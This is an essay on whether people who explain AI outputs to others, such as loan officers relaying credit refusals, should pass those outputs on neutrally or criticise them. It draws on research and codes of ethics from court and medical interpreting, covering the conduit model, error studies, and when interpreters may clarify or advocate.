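# Should people who explain AI outputs relay them neutrally or criticise them?

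## Who explains AI outputs, and the choice they face

A loan officer enters a customer's details into an automated underwriting system, software that assesses the risk of a loan, and the system returns a refusal. The officer did not make that decision and cannot see how the software reached it, but the customer wants to know what went wrong and what would change the result. In *From Tool to Agent*, a study of sixteen workers in the United States (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), one loan officer said in an interview that "part of my job is to educate", but had only a "no" or a "refer with caution" to teach from.

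The officer is a human explainer, someone who puts an AI output into terms that another person can understand or act on. Police analysts do this with crime predictions, recruiters with candidate rankings, nurses with hospital alerts and mathematicians with machine-written proofs. All of them must choose whether to pass the output on as it stands or also question it, correct it and warn about harm it may do.

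### The parties

An explained output involves up to five parties. The source is the AI system that produced the output. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, and it usually pays the explainer's wages. The other three are the explainer, the recipient who hears the explanation, and the affected person who lives with the decision. In the loan case, the customer is both the recipient and the affected person. When a police analyst explains a risk score to a detective, the detective is the recipient, and the affected person is the one being scored, who is not in the room and cannot ask questions.

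One person can also be both a recipient and an explainer of AI outputs. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software toolkit for readable model explanations, uses the word "bridges" for people who know enough about both the model and the audience to choose a useful explanation. Its example is a hypothetical estate agent who consults a house-price model to settle on an opening offer, then picks which of the model's explanations to show her clients. She picks the ones that support the offer she is recommending, so her clients see only her selection, even if every explanation in it is accurate.

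### Explaining, deciding, overseeing and auditing

Loan officers can have quite different jobs. In the loan scenario in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), senior staff at the lender set the rules and the employee at the counter "simply communicates the decision to the applicant". In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), by contrast, the loan officer typically makes the final decision, with help from software that shows past borrowers similar to the applicant.

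Lee and colleagues found both arrangements in workplaces. Radiologists treated the software's findings as suggestions and made the final call, whereas bankers relayed the system's outputs to customers and answered for decisions they had not made. A radiologist who doubts the software can therefore overrule it, but a banker can often do little more than tell someone. Sometimes it is unclear who makes the decision. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient is the decision-maker when the two discuss a system's treatment advice, since the doctor chooses what to propose and the patient chooses whether to accept it.

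European consumer law treats explaining a decision and reviewing it as separate steps. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers lenders that assess creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data. Their customers can demand human intervention, which consists of the rights to receive a clear explanation, to put their own point of view, and to have the assessment and the decision reviewed. Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a legal news site. The article does not require one employee to do all of this, so a bank could apparently comply by having the loan officer explain the decision and a colleague review it. The officer's explanation would then change nothing unless the customer asked for a review.

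Overseeing a system is different again, because it means watching how the system performs over many cases, with the power to correct or stop it. Banks sometimes combine oversight and explanation. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a study of banks and the authorities that supervise them, the human in the loop is usually an adviser who informs the customer and also "acts as a potential ethical safeguard". The safeguard is only potential because advisers meet customers one at a time, and those without authority over the system can safeguard very little.

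Auditors investigate the system before its release or after something has gone wrong. Tomsett and colleagues call them examiners and give financial regulators and ombudsmen as the examples for lending. Auditors can examine evidence that an explainer can't get from a single loan refusal, such as how error rates differ between social groups. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose that strong disparities in these rates should count as a warning that a deployer may be serving its own interests at the public's expense.

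### Opaque models and after-the-fact explanations

Much of the explainer's difficulty comes from opacity, which means that people cannot tell how the model turns inputs into outputs. *Data over dialogue* (2025), on AI in medicine, uses the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between three kinds of opacity. In the first, an owner conceals the workings on purpose. In the second, a user lacks the technical knowledge to follow them. In the third, the workings fit human reasoning so badly that expertise hardly helps, because the model optimises over a very large number of dimensions while people think with a few meaningful concepts. Neural networks, which learn to predict from vast amounts of data, are the usual example of the third kind. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the way they learn is obscure, as well as what they have learned.

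A loan officer may run into all three kinds, and it helps to know which one applies. Cofone and Strandburg think people often overstate the technical kind, since deployers could disclose a good deal about even the least intelligible model, including the characteristics of its training data. Deployers justify their silence by citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system. So an officer who tells a customer that nobody can know why the model rejected the application may unintentionally present the bank's policy as a fact about the technology.

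An after-the-fact, or "post-hoc", explanation accounts for an output that already exists, without making the model itself any easier to understand. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) gives a credit example. A neural network estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. If the risk is too high, a second program looks for the main cause and might identify a high number of credit inquiries on the applicant's accounts. The officer at such a bank relays the outputs of both programs, and the stated reason can be wrong even where the refusal is sound. An explanation that sounds as if it matches how the system reached its output is plausible, but it is faithful only if it does match.

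### Why people do this work at all

Language models can explain their own outputs in fluent prose, but one reason to pay a person to do it is that the fluency can mislead. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) judge these self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to whatever produced the answer. The researchers also cite studies in which people found the explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

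This weakness may be shrinking. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested how often models could edit an input so that their own prediction changed, as if a credit model had to rewrite a rejected application into one it would approve. Larger models succeeded more often across tasks and model families, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success rate. Herrewijnen and colleagues are wary of tests built on artificial inputs, which may contain patterns that a model can exploit, so the result is encouraging but not decisive.

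Faithfulness is a weak argument for using people, because the person explaining an output often knows no more about how the model works than the customer does. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed sixteen drivers at a South Korean ride-pooling service, where software assigns several passengers to one vehicle and keeps revising the route. The drivers became explainers because they were in the vehicle when passengers asked about detours. They had little training in the software's logic and little access to it, and they pieced together reasons from experience.

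I suspect that people often explain AI outputs simply because they were already there. There are better reasons to have a person do it. A loan officer can take follow-up questions and may know circumstances that the model did not weigh, such as the medical or insurance trouble behind a bankruptcy. European borrowers can now insist on a human. Many people also say they want one, though this doesn't show whether they think that person should criticise the AI's output. In PwC's *Consumer Lending Radar Survey 2026*, three out of four consumers wanted a human involved in loan approvals and closings, although half of borrowers said AI had helped them make a borrowing decision. According to Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It*, more than 70% of Americans want a right to deal with a human rather than an AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings,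 and both regular users of AI and novices supported the idea.

### From conduit to critical intermediary

A conduit is an intermediary who passes a message on without adding, removing or judging anything. A critical intermediary also assesses the message and may question it, add context or warn about it. An explainer can take either role or fall anywhere between them.

Suppose the underwriting system returns a refusal with the reason "number of recent credit inquiries". At the conduit end, the officer reads those words out. A little further along, the officer explains that several lenders have checked the customer's file lately and that the system counts this against the customer. Even this takes judgement, because the officer has to decide what an inquiry is, which details to leave out and how bad to make it sound. Further still, the officer gives the same explanation but adds a personal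 doubt, and labels it as such, that the checks all came from one week of comparing mortgages and the system may have misread them. Attribution means making clear to the customer, as the officer does here, which part is the system's reason and which is the officer's opinion. At the far end, the officer decides that the real problem is the customer's income, says so, and never mentions the inquiries.

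Substitution means replacing the system's message with one's own judgement without saying so. It is hard to place on the range between neutral relay and criticism, because how much an explainer judges is separate from how openly they do it. The officer who voices a doubt and the officer who swaps the reason may have made the same assessment of the system, but only the first lets the customer know. An objection to silent replacement therefore does not extend to open criticism.

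Some of what the ride-pooling drivers did is harder to classify. One of them would tell passengers that "this is set as the most efficient route overall". The software had not given the driver a reason for the route, so the driver was not replacing one. But the explanation was the driver's own reconstruction, and passengers had no way of knowing that.

### Impartial without being neutral

An explainer who criticises an output can still be impartial, which means favouring no party. Such an explainer is not neutral, because neutrality means taking no position on the content or the outcome. The United Nations makes the same distinction in its peacekeeping principles, asking peacekeepers to be impartial towards the parties to a conflict "but not neutral in the execution of their mandate". It compares them to a good referee, who penalises fouls but favours neither team.

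By that reasoning, a loan officer can point out an apparent error in a score and remain impartial, provided the officer would do so whether the error hurt the applicant or the bank. An officer who speaks up only when the applicant stands to gain is advocating, which means acting on behalf of one party beyond conveying messages. The comparison with a referee is somewhat generous to the officer, because referees have a rulebook and the authority to stop play, and neither team pays their salary.

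### Why interpreting is the comparison

Many occupations involve passing on messages. A lawyer conveys the other side's offer and a doctor conveys a laboratory result, but the lawyer also advises and the doctor also treats, so it is hard to say which of their duties come from the conveying. An interpreter's whole task is to convey speech or signing between people without a common language. The recipients also cannot check what they are told. A patient who needs an interpreter to understand a surgeon, for example, cannot compare the interpreter's version with what the surgeon said. The loan customer is in much the same position, hearing the officer's account but unable to see the model.

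Interpreters have therefore had to work out, through decades of argument, what an intermediary owes to people who must take the message on trust: how closely a translation must match the original, when to step in, and what to do when they see harm. Not all of their answers will apply to explaining AI outputs, because an interpreter understands the speaker's language and can usually ask what the speaker meant. The loan officer who sees "refer with caution" on the screen may be unable to do either.

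## The conduit model in interpreting, and what accuracy studies found

Interpreters' strictest answer to these questions is the conduit model, under which an interpreter repeats everything in the other language exactly as the speaker said it. Clifford (2004), in *Is Fidelity Ethical?*, describes a Canadian training session where the model led to a reprimand. One interpreter there had worked with a recent immigrant who believed that her husband had died of leukaemia. A clinician had since told the woman that it was AIDS and taken a blood sample. Her family doctor hurried in, looked at a printout and said, "Yup, you're positive." The interpreter told her that "the tests are positive", hoping that the less direct wording would leave her able to follow what the doctor said next.

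The trainer called this unfaithful and therefore unethical. He argued that nobody would have softened the doctor's words if the patient had spoken English, so the interpreter should not have softened them either. Clifford points out that the trainer argued on purely moral grounds and cited no evidence about what interpreters do or what clinicians want from them.

### Where the model came from

Translators argued about fidelity long before interpreting was a profession. In 1506 the Dutch humanist Erasmus wrote that he had tried to translate Greek poems "almost word for word", whereas Cicero had used as many or as few words as the sense required. Metzger (1999) observes in *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation* that both approaches assume translators should not influence the texts they work with.

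Researchers studying conference interpreting treated this premise more like an engineering problem. Conference interpreters work from long, formal speeches and rarely deal directly with their listeners, so researchers could study them by comparing the original speech with the interpretation. They timed the lag between hearing and speaking, counted pauses, and estimated that the ideal input speed was about 95 to 120 words a minute. Metzger thinks this kind of research helped preserve the idea of the interpreter as a machine.

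Sign language interpreters had a moral reason for adopting the conduit model. Before their profession existed, Deaf people depended on hearing relatives and friends, known as helpers. Clifford describes how helpers gave advice, made decisions for the Deaf person and passed confidential information to the authorities when they thought it best. They also edited what they interpreted to fit what they believed the Deaf person could understand. American interpreters founded the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf in 1964 and published its first manual a year later. The profession turned sharply against helping and began comparing the interpreter to a telephone wire. In this branch of interpreting, the conduit model began as protection against well-meaning helpers, and proposals that intermediaries use more of their own judgement should take that history into account.

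American courts used interpreters much more after the federal Court Interpreters Act of 1978, having come to accept that a defendant who cannot follow the proceedings does not get a fair trial. In *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson found that court staff assumed the interpreter was "nothing short of a machine". The assumption suits an adversarial trial. Lawyers choose the form of a question as carefully as its content, and jurors weigh how a witness talks as well as what they say, so an interpreter who tidies up either the form or the content changes the evidence. The law of evidence also supports the assumption, since courts often treat an interpreted statement as the speaker's own.

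The model spread from conference and sign language interpreting to community interpreting, which covers hospitals, social services and government offices. Clifford also draws on the linguist Michael Reddy to explain why the model seems natural. In everyday English, people talk as if words were containers for thoughts, as when someone tells a confused speaker to "get your thoughts across better". On this view, an interpreter only has to move the meaning from one container to another.

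Around 1995, when medical interpreters in Massachusetts introduced standards, professionals interpreted in only 15% of medical encounters with patients who spoke little English, according to *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment* (2026). Relatives, friends and other untrained people interpreted in 39%, and patients had no language help in the other 46%.

### What codes of ethics require

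Codes of ethics turned the model into rules. The 2013 edition of Australia's code required interpreters to relay everything "without altering, adding or omitting anything". Santamaría Ciordia, in *A conceptual and contemporary approach to the evolution of impartiality*, quotes a further rule from the code, under which interpreters must not make a rambling reply more articulate and must interpret an answer even if it makes no sense or has nothing to do with the question. The American national standards for healthcare interpreters are similar. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* (Ta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as requiring professionals to render all messages without adding, omitting or substituting.

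Several codes also require interpreters to speak in the first person. When a witness says she was at home, the interpreter says "I was at home" rather than "she says she was at home", so "I" refers to the witness, not the interpreter.

On impartiality, the Australian code stated that interpreters "should not voice their opinion", and Canada's 2007 standards required them not to "give advice or express any personal opinion". These are rules of neutrality rather than impartiality, since an interpreter could break them without favouring anyone.

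However, professional bodies do not always want interpreters only to relay words, and some codes allow them to clarify a misunderstanding or respond to harm. NAJIT, the American association of court interpreters, expects its members to notice when communication is failing. Its paper *Consecutive Interpreting at the Witness Stand* (2021) argues against having one interpreter interpret the questions and another the answers, partly because a lawyer and a witness may misread each other for cultural reasons, and an interpreter who hears only half of the exchange will miss the misunderstanding.

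### The case for a conduit

The simplest argument for the model, contained in the trainer's test, is that each party should hear what the other said. A patient who hears "the tests are positive" doesn't learn that her doctor breaks such news with a "yup", which she might want to know before deciding whether to come back. Interpreters are also poorly placed to judge which details matter. Hale, in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, retells an exchange from Berk-Seligson's recordings in which a defence lawyer asked for a second time, "What was his destination?" The interpreter, apparently trying to save time, told him, "I translated that, sir." The lawyer replied, "Try again." Lawyers repeat questions in cross-examination to stress a point or draw out a contradiction, but the interpreter thought the lawyer had repeated this one by mistake.

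A second argument for the conduit rule is that interpreters have power over listeners who cannot check what they hear. Berk-Seligson warns that a biased interpreter can make a witness sound more to blame, or less, and may do so without meaning to. The conduit rule gives interpreters no discretion to abuse. Like the objection to substitution, though, this argument counts far more against hidden changes than against open criticism.

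The rule also makes errors easier to identify. If an interpreter may not add or remove anything, a second interpreter can compare a recording of the original with the interpreted version and mark every difference as a mistake. An interpreter who is free to adapt the message can defend almost any difference as a matter of judgement. This matters to courts because defence lawyers increasingly appeal on the grounds that the interpreting was poor.

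### Wadensjö's kinds of rendition

The most widely used system for describing how closely interpreters follow the rule comes from Cecilia Wadensjö, a Swedish researcher who recorded interpreters at work. She calls each thing a doctor or patient says an original, and each version the interpreter produces a rendition. Major and Napier list her eight categories of rendition.

Suppose a patient tells a nurse, through an interpreter, "My chest feels tight when I climb stairs, but only a little." The nurse asks how long this has been going on. The patient answers, "Since Easter," then mutters, "I don't want to be a nuisance." The interpreter could handle this in any of the following ways.

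| Category | What the interpreter does | In the invented exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Gives the same explicit content in roughly the same style | "My chest feels tight when I climb stairs, but only a little." |
| Expanded | Adds explicit information | "My chest feels tight when I climb stairs or do anything tiring, but only a little." |
| Reduced | Leaves some information out | "My chest feels tight when I climb stairs." |
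| Substituted | Leaves something out and puts something else in | "My chest hurts badly when I climb stairs." |
| Summarised | Combines two or more originals | "I've had slight tightness in my chest on the stairs since Easter." |
| Multi-part | Splits one original around an interruption, which goes untranslated | "My chest feels tight when I climb stairs" (the nurse asks, "Which side?") "but only a little." |
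| Non-rendition | Says something that matches no original | "Nurse, could you speak more slowly?" |
| Zero rendition | Leaves an original untranslated | Nothing, after the patient's remark about being a nuisance |

By this scheme "the tests are positive" is a substituted rendition, since the interpreter dropped the "you" and added the tests. The categories describe interpreters' choices but don't grade them. The reduced version above might send a patient with mild symptoms to the emergency department, while an interpreter who asks a speaker to slow down is following ordinary good practice, even though the request translates nothing. Major and Napier recommend judging whether a rendition was appropriate in context. Researchers can also use the scheme to examine impartiality. Cheung (2017) did so in *Non-renditions in court interpreting* by collecting what court interpreters said on their own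 account rather than as translation.

### Errors in medical interpreting

The best-known medical study is *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012). The researchers recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted at 20 of the visits, ad hoc interpreters (untrained people such as relatives) interpreted at 27, and the other ten had no interpreter. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% of them could have affected the patient's care. That share was 12% with professionals, but it was no lower with ad hoc interpreters (22%) than with no interpreter (20%).

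Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less training. Only 2% of the better-trained group's errors were potentially consequential, compared with 12% for the other group. Years of experience made no clear difference. Training wasn't randomly assigned, so some of the gap may be because careful people seek out more of it.

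An earlier study by Flores's group, from 2003, covered 13 visits to a hospital clinic. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023) reports that 77% of errors in visits with ad hoc interpreters were clinically significant, compared with 53% in visits with hospital interpreters. The later study also found a lower share for professional interpreters, but its figure of 12% is so far from 53% that neither can be taken as typical of professional interpreters.

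Many of the errors in the 2003 study were false fluency, the use of wrong or non-existent words in the other language. In visits with a hospital interpreter, clinicians made 76% of these errors themselves by trying out their own Spanish. The interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone in 58% of those cases, and did not correct the clinician in the other 42%.

In *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters* (2015), Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues looked at the same question in adult primary care. They recorded 32 visits at a Californian public hospital in 2005 and divided the talk into 2,944 segments. Ad hoc (untrained) interpreters got 54% of segments wrong, compared with 25% for professionals in the room and 23% for professionals on a video screen. Ad hoc interpreters also left out twice as much as professionals, and in 16% of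 segments they answered a question themselves instead of interpreting it, which professionals did in only 1%. However, only five visits used ad hoc interpreters, and the comparison was too imprecise to show whether the professionals in the room also made fewer clinically serious errors.

Error counts like these need careful reading because the coding scheme is based on the conduit standard, so an addition counts as an error even when it helps. Nápoles and colleagues did, however, count it as accurate when an interpreter asked a question to get something right. They also had two doctors rate how much each error mattered, and only 7.1% were rated moderately or highly significant. Most departures were apparently harmless, but in one case a physician prescribed two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours and the interpreter told the patient every four hours.

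The clinicians in these visits could not reliably tell good interpreting from bad. They later gave professional interpreters and untrained relatives similar ratings. Patients rated professionals on video higher than relatives, but rated professionals in the room no higher. This weakens the argument that the conduit rule makes errors traceable. It does so in principle, but someone has to keep the original and compare it with the interpretation, and in an ordinary consultation nobody does. AI outputs may be easier to check this way, since a bank can store its software's output and compare it with what the loan officer told the customer.

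A written record does not help if it repeats the interpreter's errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) reports a test of two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe copied 11 of the errors into its notes and the other copied 12. They most often copied errors in rendering what the patient said, with one scribe reproducing eight out of ten and the other all ten. A doctor who reads such a note will probably take the interpreter's mistake for the patient's own words.

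Human interpreters, too, seem to relay patients' speech less accurately than clinicians' speech. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study of 20 emergency interviews, found that relatives left out and added more when interpreting a patient's Azeri into Persian than in the other direction. Relatives who lived with the patient added the most, presumably because they knew more about the patient.

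Some losses are hard to see in a transcript. Ta and colleagues studied 27 consultations in Wisconsin in which Hmong patients told 93 stories about their pain. The patients showed how bad the pain was by raising their voices, drawing out sounds and repeating key words. The interpreters, who often summarised, seldom conveyed this, and the clinicians may have missed chances to respond with sympathy. An interpreter can therefore report every symptom correctly and still make the patient seem calmer than they are.

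### Politeness and hedging in court

Courtroom researchers have studied this loss of manner more closely, because manner affects whether jurors believe a witness. In US experiments, William O'Barr and colleagues gave mock jurors the same testimony in two styles, one of which was full of hesitations, heavy politeness and hedges such as "sort of" or "I think". Jurors found witnesses who spoke that way less credible, competent and intelligent.

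Berk-Seligson observed American courts for seven months and recorded 114 hours of proceedings, in which 18 interpreters worked between English and Spanish. She found that they tended to shift witnesses' testimony towards the weaker style. In one example that Hale reproduces, a defendant says "Es una casa chica" ("It's a small house"), and the interpreter says, "Well, it's a small house."

To find out whether such changes mattered, Berk-Seligson had mock jurors listen to Spanish testimony with one of two English interpretations. In the hedging experiment, the witness hedged often in Spanish, and one interpretation kept the hedges while the other dropped them. Jurors thought significantly less of the witness when they heard the hedges. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) used the same method to test polite forms of address. The version that kept them made the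 witness seem more convincing, trustworthy, competent and intelligent. An interpreter who trims a witness's speech may therefore unintentionally help the witness by cutting hedges, or harm the witness by cutting polite forms such as "sir".

However, whether the interpreter kept or dropped the hedges did not significantly change how jurors who knew Spanish saw the witness. Hale suspects that they ignored the interpreter and listened to the original. They still rated the witness as more competent and intelligent when the interpreter kept the witness's politeness, but no more trustworthy or convincing. Hale thinks they may have been rating the interpreter instead. If she is right, an intermediary has much less influence over people who can check the source themselves.

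Interpreters alter questions as well as answers. Hale reviews three studies of how Spanish interpreters handled lawyers' questions. Berk-Seligson found that one interpreter had altered about half of 504 leading questions (questions that suggest their own answer). "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" became, in Spanish, "Did you make a report of this incident?" In the O.J. Simpson trial, one interpreter changed the content or force of 40.4% of 964 questions. In Hale's own study of 1,957 questions, 13 Australian interpreters omitted tags such as "did you not?" 52% of the time.

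Interpreters also make the opposite change. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, on dementia assessments, describes a clinician who asked in Swedish, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter made this a statement in Arabic, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient said no. The question came from a standard questionnaire, where the wording is part of the test, so the clinician recorded an answer to something they had not asked.

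Later experiments mostly support Berk-Seligson's finding that style matters. In *Well…ah…*, a prosecution witness testified through an interpreter. Mock jurors convicted the defendant 47% of the time when the testimony was free of hedges and hesitations, but 34% when it contained them. The effect varied with the jurors' dominant language, so the 13-point gap may not hold for other juries.

Hale ran the most informative follow-up. She first analysed 1,379 answers from 17 Australian court cases and found that interpreters did not consistently shift testimony towards the weaker style. They added hesitations and grammatical mistakes but cut hedges, fillers and repetitions, and individuals differed. They were not trying to reproduce how the witness spoke. She then played mock jurors several versions of testimony from four witnesses: the original Spanish, the interpretation given in court, a polished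 English version, and an English version that copied the witness's style as closely as possible, including its flaws. The polished version earned the best ratings. Three of the four court interpreters made their witness look better than the original did, and one made the witness look worse. The version that copied the witness's style drew almost the same ratings as the Spanish original.

### Impossible, or the wrong aim?

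People conclude from this research that nobody can relay a message perfectly and that interpreters should not try to, and they often treat these two conclusions as one.

The first claim is true if "perfect" means identical. French has a masculine pronoun, "il", but Bengali pronouns do not mark gender, so a translator into Bengali must either lose the gender or add words to keep it. Keeping the wording may not be enough. In *Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter*, 302 English speakers and 464 Spanish speakers heard interviews with a 7-year-old and a 14-year-old, half of them through an interpreter, and even verbatim translation changed how they saw the children.

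But the claim is easy to exaggerate. Hale complains that researchers mainly publish examples of bad interpreting and rarely study accurate interpreting, so many have decided that it is impossible. Her faithful version suggests that it is sometimes possible. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026), interpreters who had completed four-week courses put 14 recorded passages of doctors' speech into six languages. Other translators turned the results back into English, and a clinician found significant errors in 4.8% of them, compared with 33.3% for the app. The task was easier than interpreting in a clinic, since the passages were short and ran in one direction only, but this is respectable accuracy for so little training.

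The second conclusion needs its own argument, because an aim can be right even if no one can fully achieve it. Some of the examples that seem to support it only show that interpreters should be faithful to something other than the words. Hale cites an Australian case in which counsel said to an Aboriginal witness, "But the old man didn't go in the boat, did he?" The witness answered "Yes", meaning that the old man hadn't gone, and the interpreter stepped in to explain. Without the explanation, anyone used to standard English would have understood the opposite. The interpreter was still conveying what the witness meant.

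A real counterexample would be a message that the interpreter could relay accurately but should not relay without comment. In the actual Tylenol case, the physician was right, and a perfect conduit would have protected the patient. But suppose the physician had mistakenly said "every four hours", and the interpreter had read the correct dose on the box. A perfect conduit would then pass on the wrong dose. Accuracy studies cannot show what the interpreter should do here, because researchers treat the original as correct and score the interpreter against it. A person who explains AI outputs is in the same position whenever the output is wrong.

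Defenders of the conduit model can fairly answer the first conclusion by saying that an ideal nobody attains can still guide conduct. Surgical teams keep aiming for no infections even though some patients get one. The training results from Flores and colleagues fit this view, since the better-trained interpreters came closer to the ideal and made fewer errors that could hurt someone.

The reply assumes that interpreting improves as interpreters get closer to the ideal, but word-for-word closeness sometimes makes it worse. In English, a lawyer can express sarcastic suspicion by adding a question tag with a falling tone. Hale explains that a Spanish tag would turn the remark into a sincere question, so she recommends leaving it out and opening with "Así que" ("So"). This conveys the lawyer's meaning better than a literal translation would. Interpreters therefore can't use the advice to "be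 faithful" until someone specifies what they should be faithful to.

The conduit ideal can also mislead the people who rely on the interpreter. Interpreters who try to be perfect conduits will probably make fewer changes than those who don't. But a judge who thinks the interpreter is already a perfect conduit has no reason to check for changes, and most of the court staff Berk-Seligson observed seem to have thought of interpreters this way.

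## When interpreters clarify, advocate or report harm

Suppose again that a physician tells a patient to take two tablets every four hours, and the interpreter has read "every six hours" on the box. The interpreter could relay the instruction as given and then tell both people, speaking openly as the interpreter, that the box gives a longer interval. That is better than passing on the mistake without comment or silently correcting it. Written rules for American healthcare interpreters cover interventions ranging from asking someone to speak up to reporting a clinician. Interpreters in American courts have far less freedom to intervene.

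*National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), requires accuracy so that each party can "know precisely what each speaker has said". The California Healthcare Interpreters Association's *California Standards for Healthcare Interpreters* (2002) had already described four roles, in rising order of controversy: message converter, message clarifier, cultural clarifier and patient advocate. NCIHC's later guidance, *Interpreter Advocacy in Healthcare Encounters* (Kontrimas, Langan and colleagues, 2021), rejects the idea of separate roles because it had led people to think that an interpreter who advocates has stopped being an interpreter. It instead describes one role with several interventions, some routine and others very rare.

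### From asking for a repeat to reporting harm

Interpreters may ask for a repeat when they did not hear or understand, and may stop people who talk over each other. NCIHC's transparency rule requires them to let both parties know when they are speaking for themselves. CHIA suggests opening with "The interpreter would like to say…", because interpreters relay speech in the first person, so "I don't understand" would otherwise seem to come from the patient. The interruption is minor, but CHIA still prefers interpreters to let the parties sort out small confusions themselves.

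If a word seems to confuse someone, the interpreter may point it out to both parties and ask the speaker to put it more simply. The speaker should do the explaining, because an interpreter who has heard doctors explain insulin fifty times might still get it wrong for this patient. CHIA tells employers not to ask interpreters to educate patients just because they have interpreted the same information before. Sometimes doctor and patient talk about different things without realising it or looking confused. If that goes on for several exchanges, Kontrimas and colleagues would let the interpreter stop the conversation, point out the mismatch and leave them to restate what they meant.

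Explaining a cultural reference is riskier because the interpreter adds knowledge that neither party supplied. NCIHC's standards permit it when a significant cultural misunderstanding arises. Kontrimas and colleagues want interpreters to offer the explanation as a hypothesis, because sharing a patient's background does not make anyone an expert on how that patient lives. The interpreter then goes back to interpreting while the doctor and patient find out whether the hypothesis is right. CHIA allows somewhat more, letting interpreters also explain a custom to the doctor or a biomedical concept to the patient if asked.

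Kontrimas and colleagues add the step of sharing relevant information, which they say few people had discussed. In their example, a patient tells a nurse that he stopped taking an antibiotic early and asks about it. The nurse promises to tell the doctor, but the doctor is about to leave without mentioning it. The interpreter tells the doctor that the patient's question is still unanswered, then tells the patient what she told the doctor. If such information comes from an unconnected clinic, the interpreter should first ask whether the patient wants to share it.

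They insist that this is not advocacy, which they define as both speaking for someone and trying to persuade a person with authority to act. Another of their examples shows the difference. A clinician puts a blood pressure cuff on an arm with a port in it, a device that makes it unsafe to measure blood pressure there. The interpreter, who remembers the port from an earlier visit, says, "the interpreter believes there is a port in that arm". The interpreter says "Stop" only if the clinician starts pumping anyway. The first remark still reflects a judgement about what matters, so it isn't neutral relaying, but it leaves the decision with the clinician.

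NCIHC's Standard 31 permits advocacy during an appointment to protect someone from serious harm. Kontrimas and colleagues limit this to imminent harm and give interpreters six questions to ask first:

- Is the evidence objective and verifiable?
- Have I checked that my own feelings are not driving me?
- Am I reasonably certain that nobody else will correct the problem in time?
- Have I confirmed the facts with the patient, and does the patient understand what they imply?
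- Have I tried every milder way of alerting people?
- Is the danger still there?

Answering "no" to any of the questions rules out advocacy. Taken literally, the fourth question would rule out the "Stop" in their own example, because the interpreter has no time to consult the patient. The questions work better as a description of good judgement than as a checklist for emergencies.

They are also inconclusive when the patient objects. Kontrimas and colleagues suggest telling a reluctant patient that the interpreter has a professional duty to speak up, but if the patient still refuses, they leave the interpreter to weigh autonomy against safety. CHIA discusses a similar case, in which a patient confides something medically important and adds, "Don't tell the doctor". Interpreters lack the medical knowledge to judge how much the secret matters, and an English-speaking patient would be free to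 keep it. CHIA lists several options, from staying silent to telling the doctor without the patient's knowledge. The last option is hard to reconcile with CHIA's own account of transparency as keeping both parties fully informed.

Some harm is better reported afterwards. Under Standard 32, interpreters may advocate to correct mistreatment or abuse, such as by telling a supervisor or patient safety officer that clinicians keep relying on their own poor Spanish. When CHIA's interpreters witness discrimination, they can first remind everyone that they will interpret every remark, then ask the speaker to clarify, in case they misunderstood. If that doesn't help, they can tell the patient how to complain or document the incident for a supervisor.

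Doing any of this puts both the interpreter and the patient at risk. CHIA warns that a resentful clinician might give the patient worse care, and it makes advocacy optional partly for that reason. Some employers prohibit advocacy. Clifford, who with colleagues interviewed more than 150 clinicians, interpreters and managers in Canada, found that some interpreters thought they had to be unobtrusive for reluctant doctors to accept them. One clinician had asked an interpreter to clean out a closet after the appointment. Clinicians can also disconnect remote interpreters.

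NCIHC seems unsure whether interpreters are allowed or obliged to advocate. The standard in its *9. Advocacy*, from a draft revision of its code, says interpreters "may" advocate against serious, imminent and avoidable harm that nobody has addressed. But the accompanying text says they "should" if a clinician knows of the danger and refuses to act.

### The blunt diagnosis

In Clifford's HIV case, the interpreter changed "Yup, you're positive" to "the tests are positive". This wording broke both the trainer's conduit rule and the healthcare codes. NCIHC requires interpreters to reproduce a speaker's register, style and tone, and CHIA requires them to keep the tone even when it is rude or obscene.

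The codes would have let her do more than the trainer allowed, as long as she did it openly. She could have checked that the patient understood what "positive" meant, since in ordinary speech it sounds like good news. Under the guidance from Kontrimas and colleagues, if the patient became disoriented, incoherent or withdrawn, she would have told the doctor that she was going to ask how the patient was feeling, explained why, and then asked. If the patient could no longer follow, she could have told the doctor, and asked for a private word if he ignored her.

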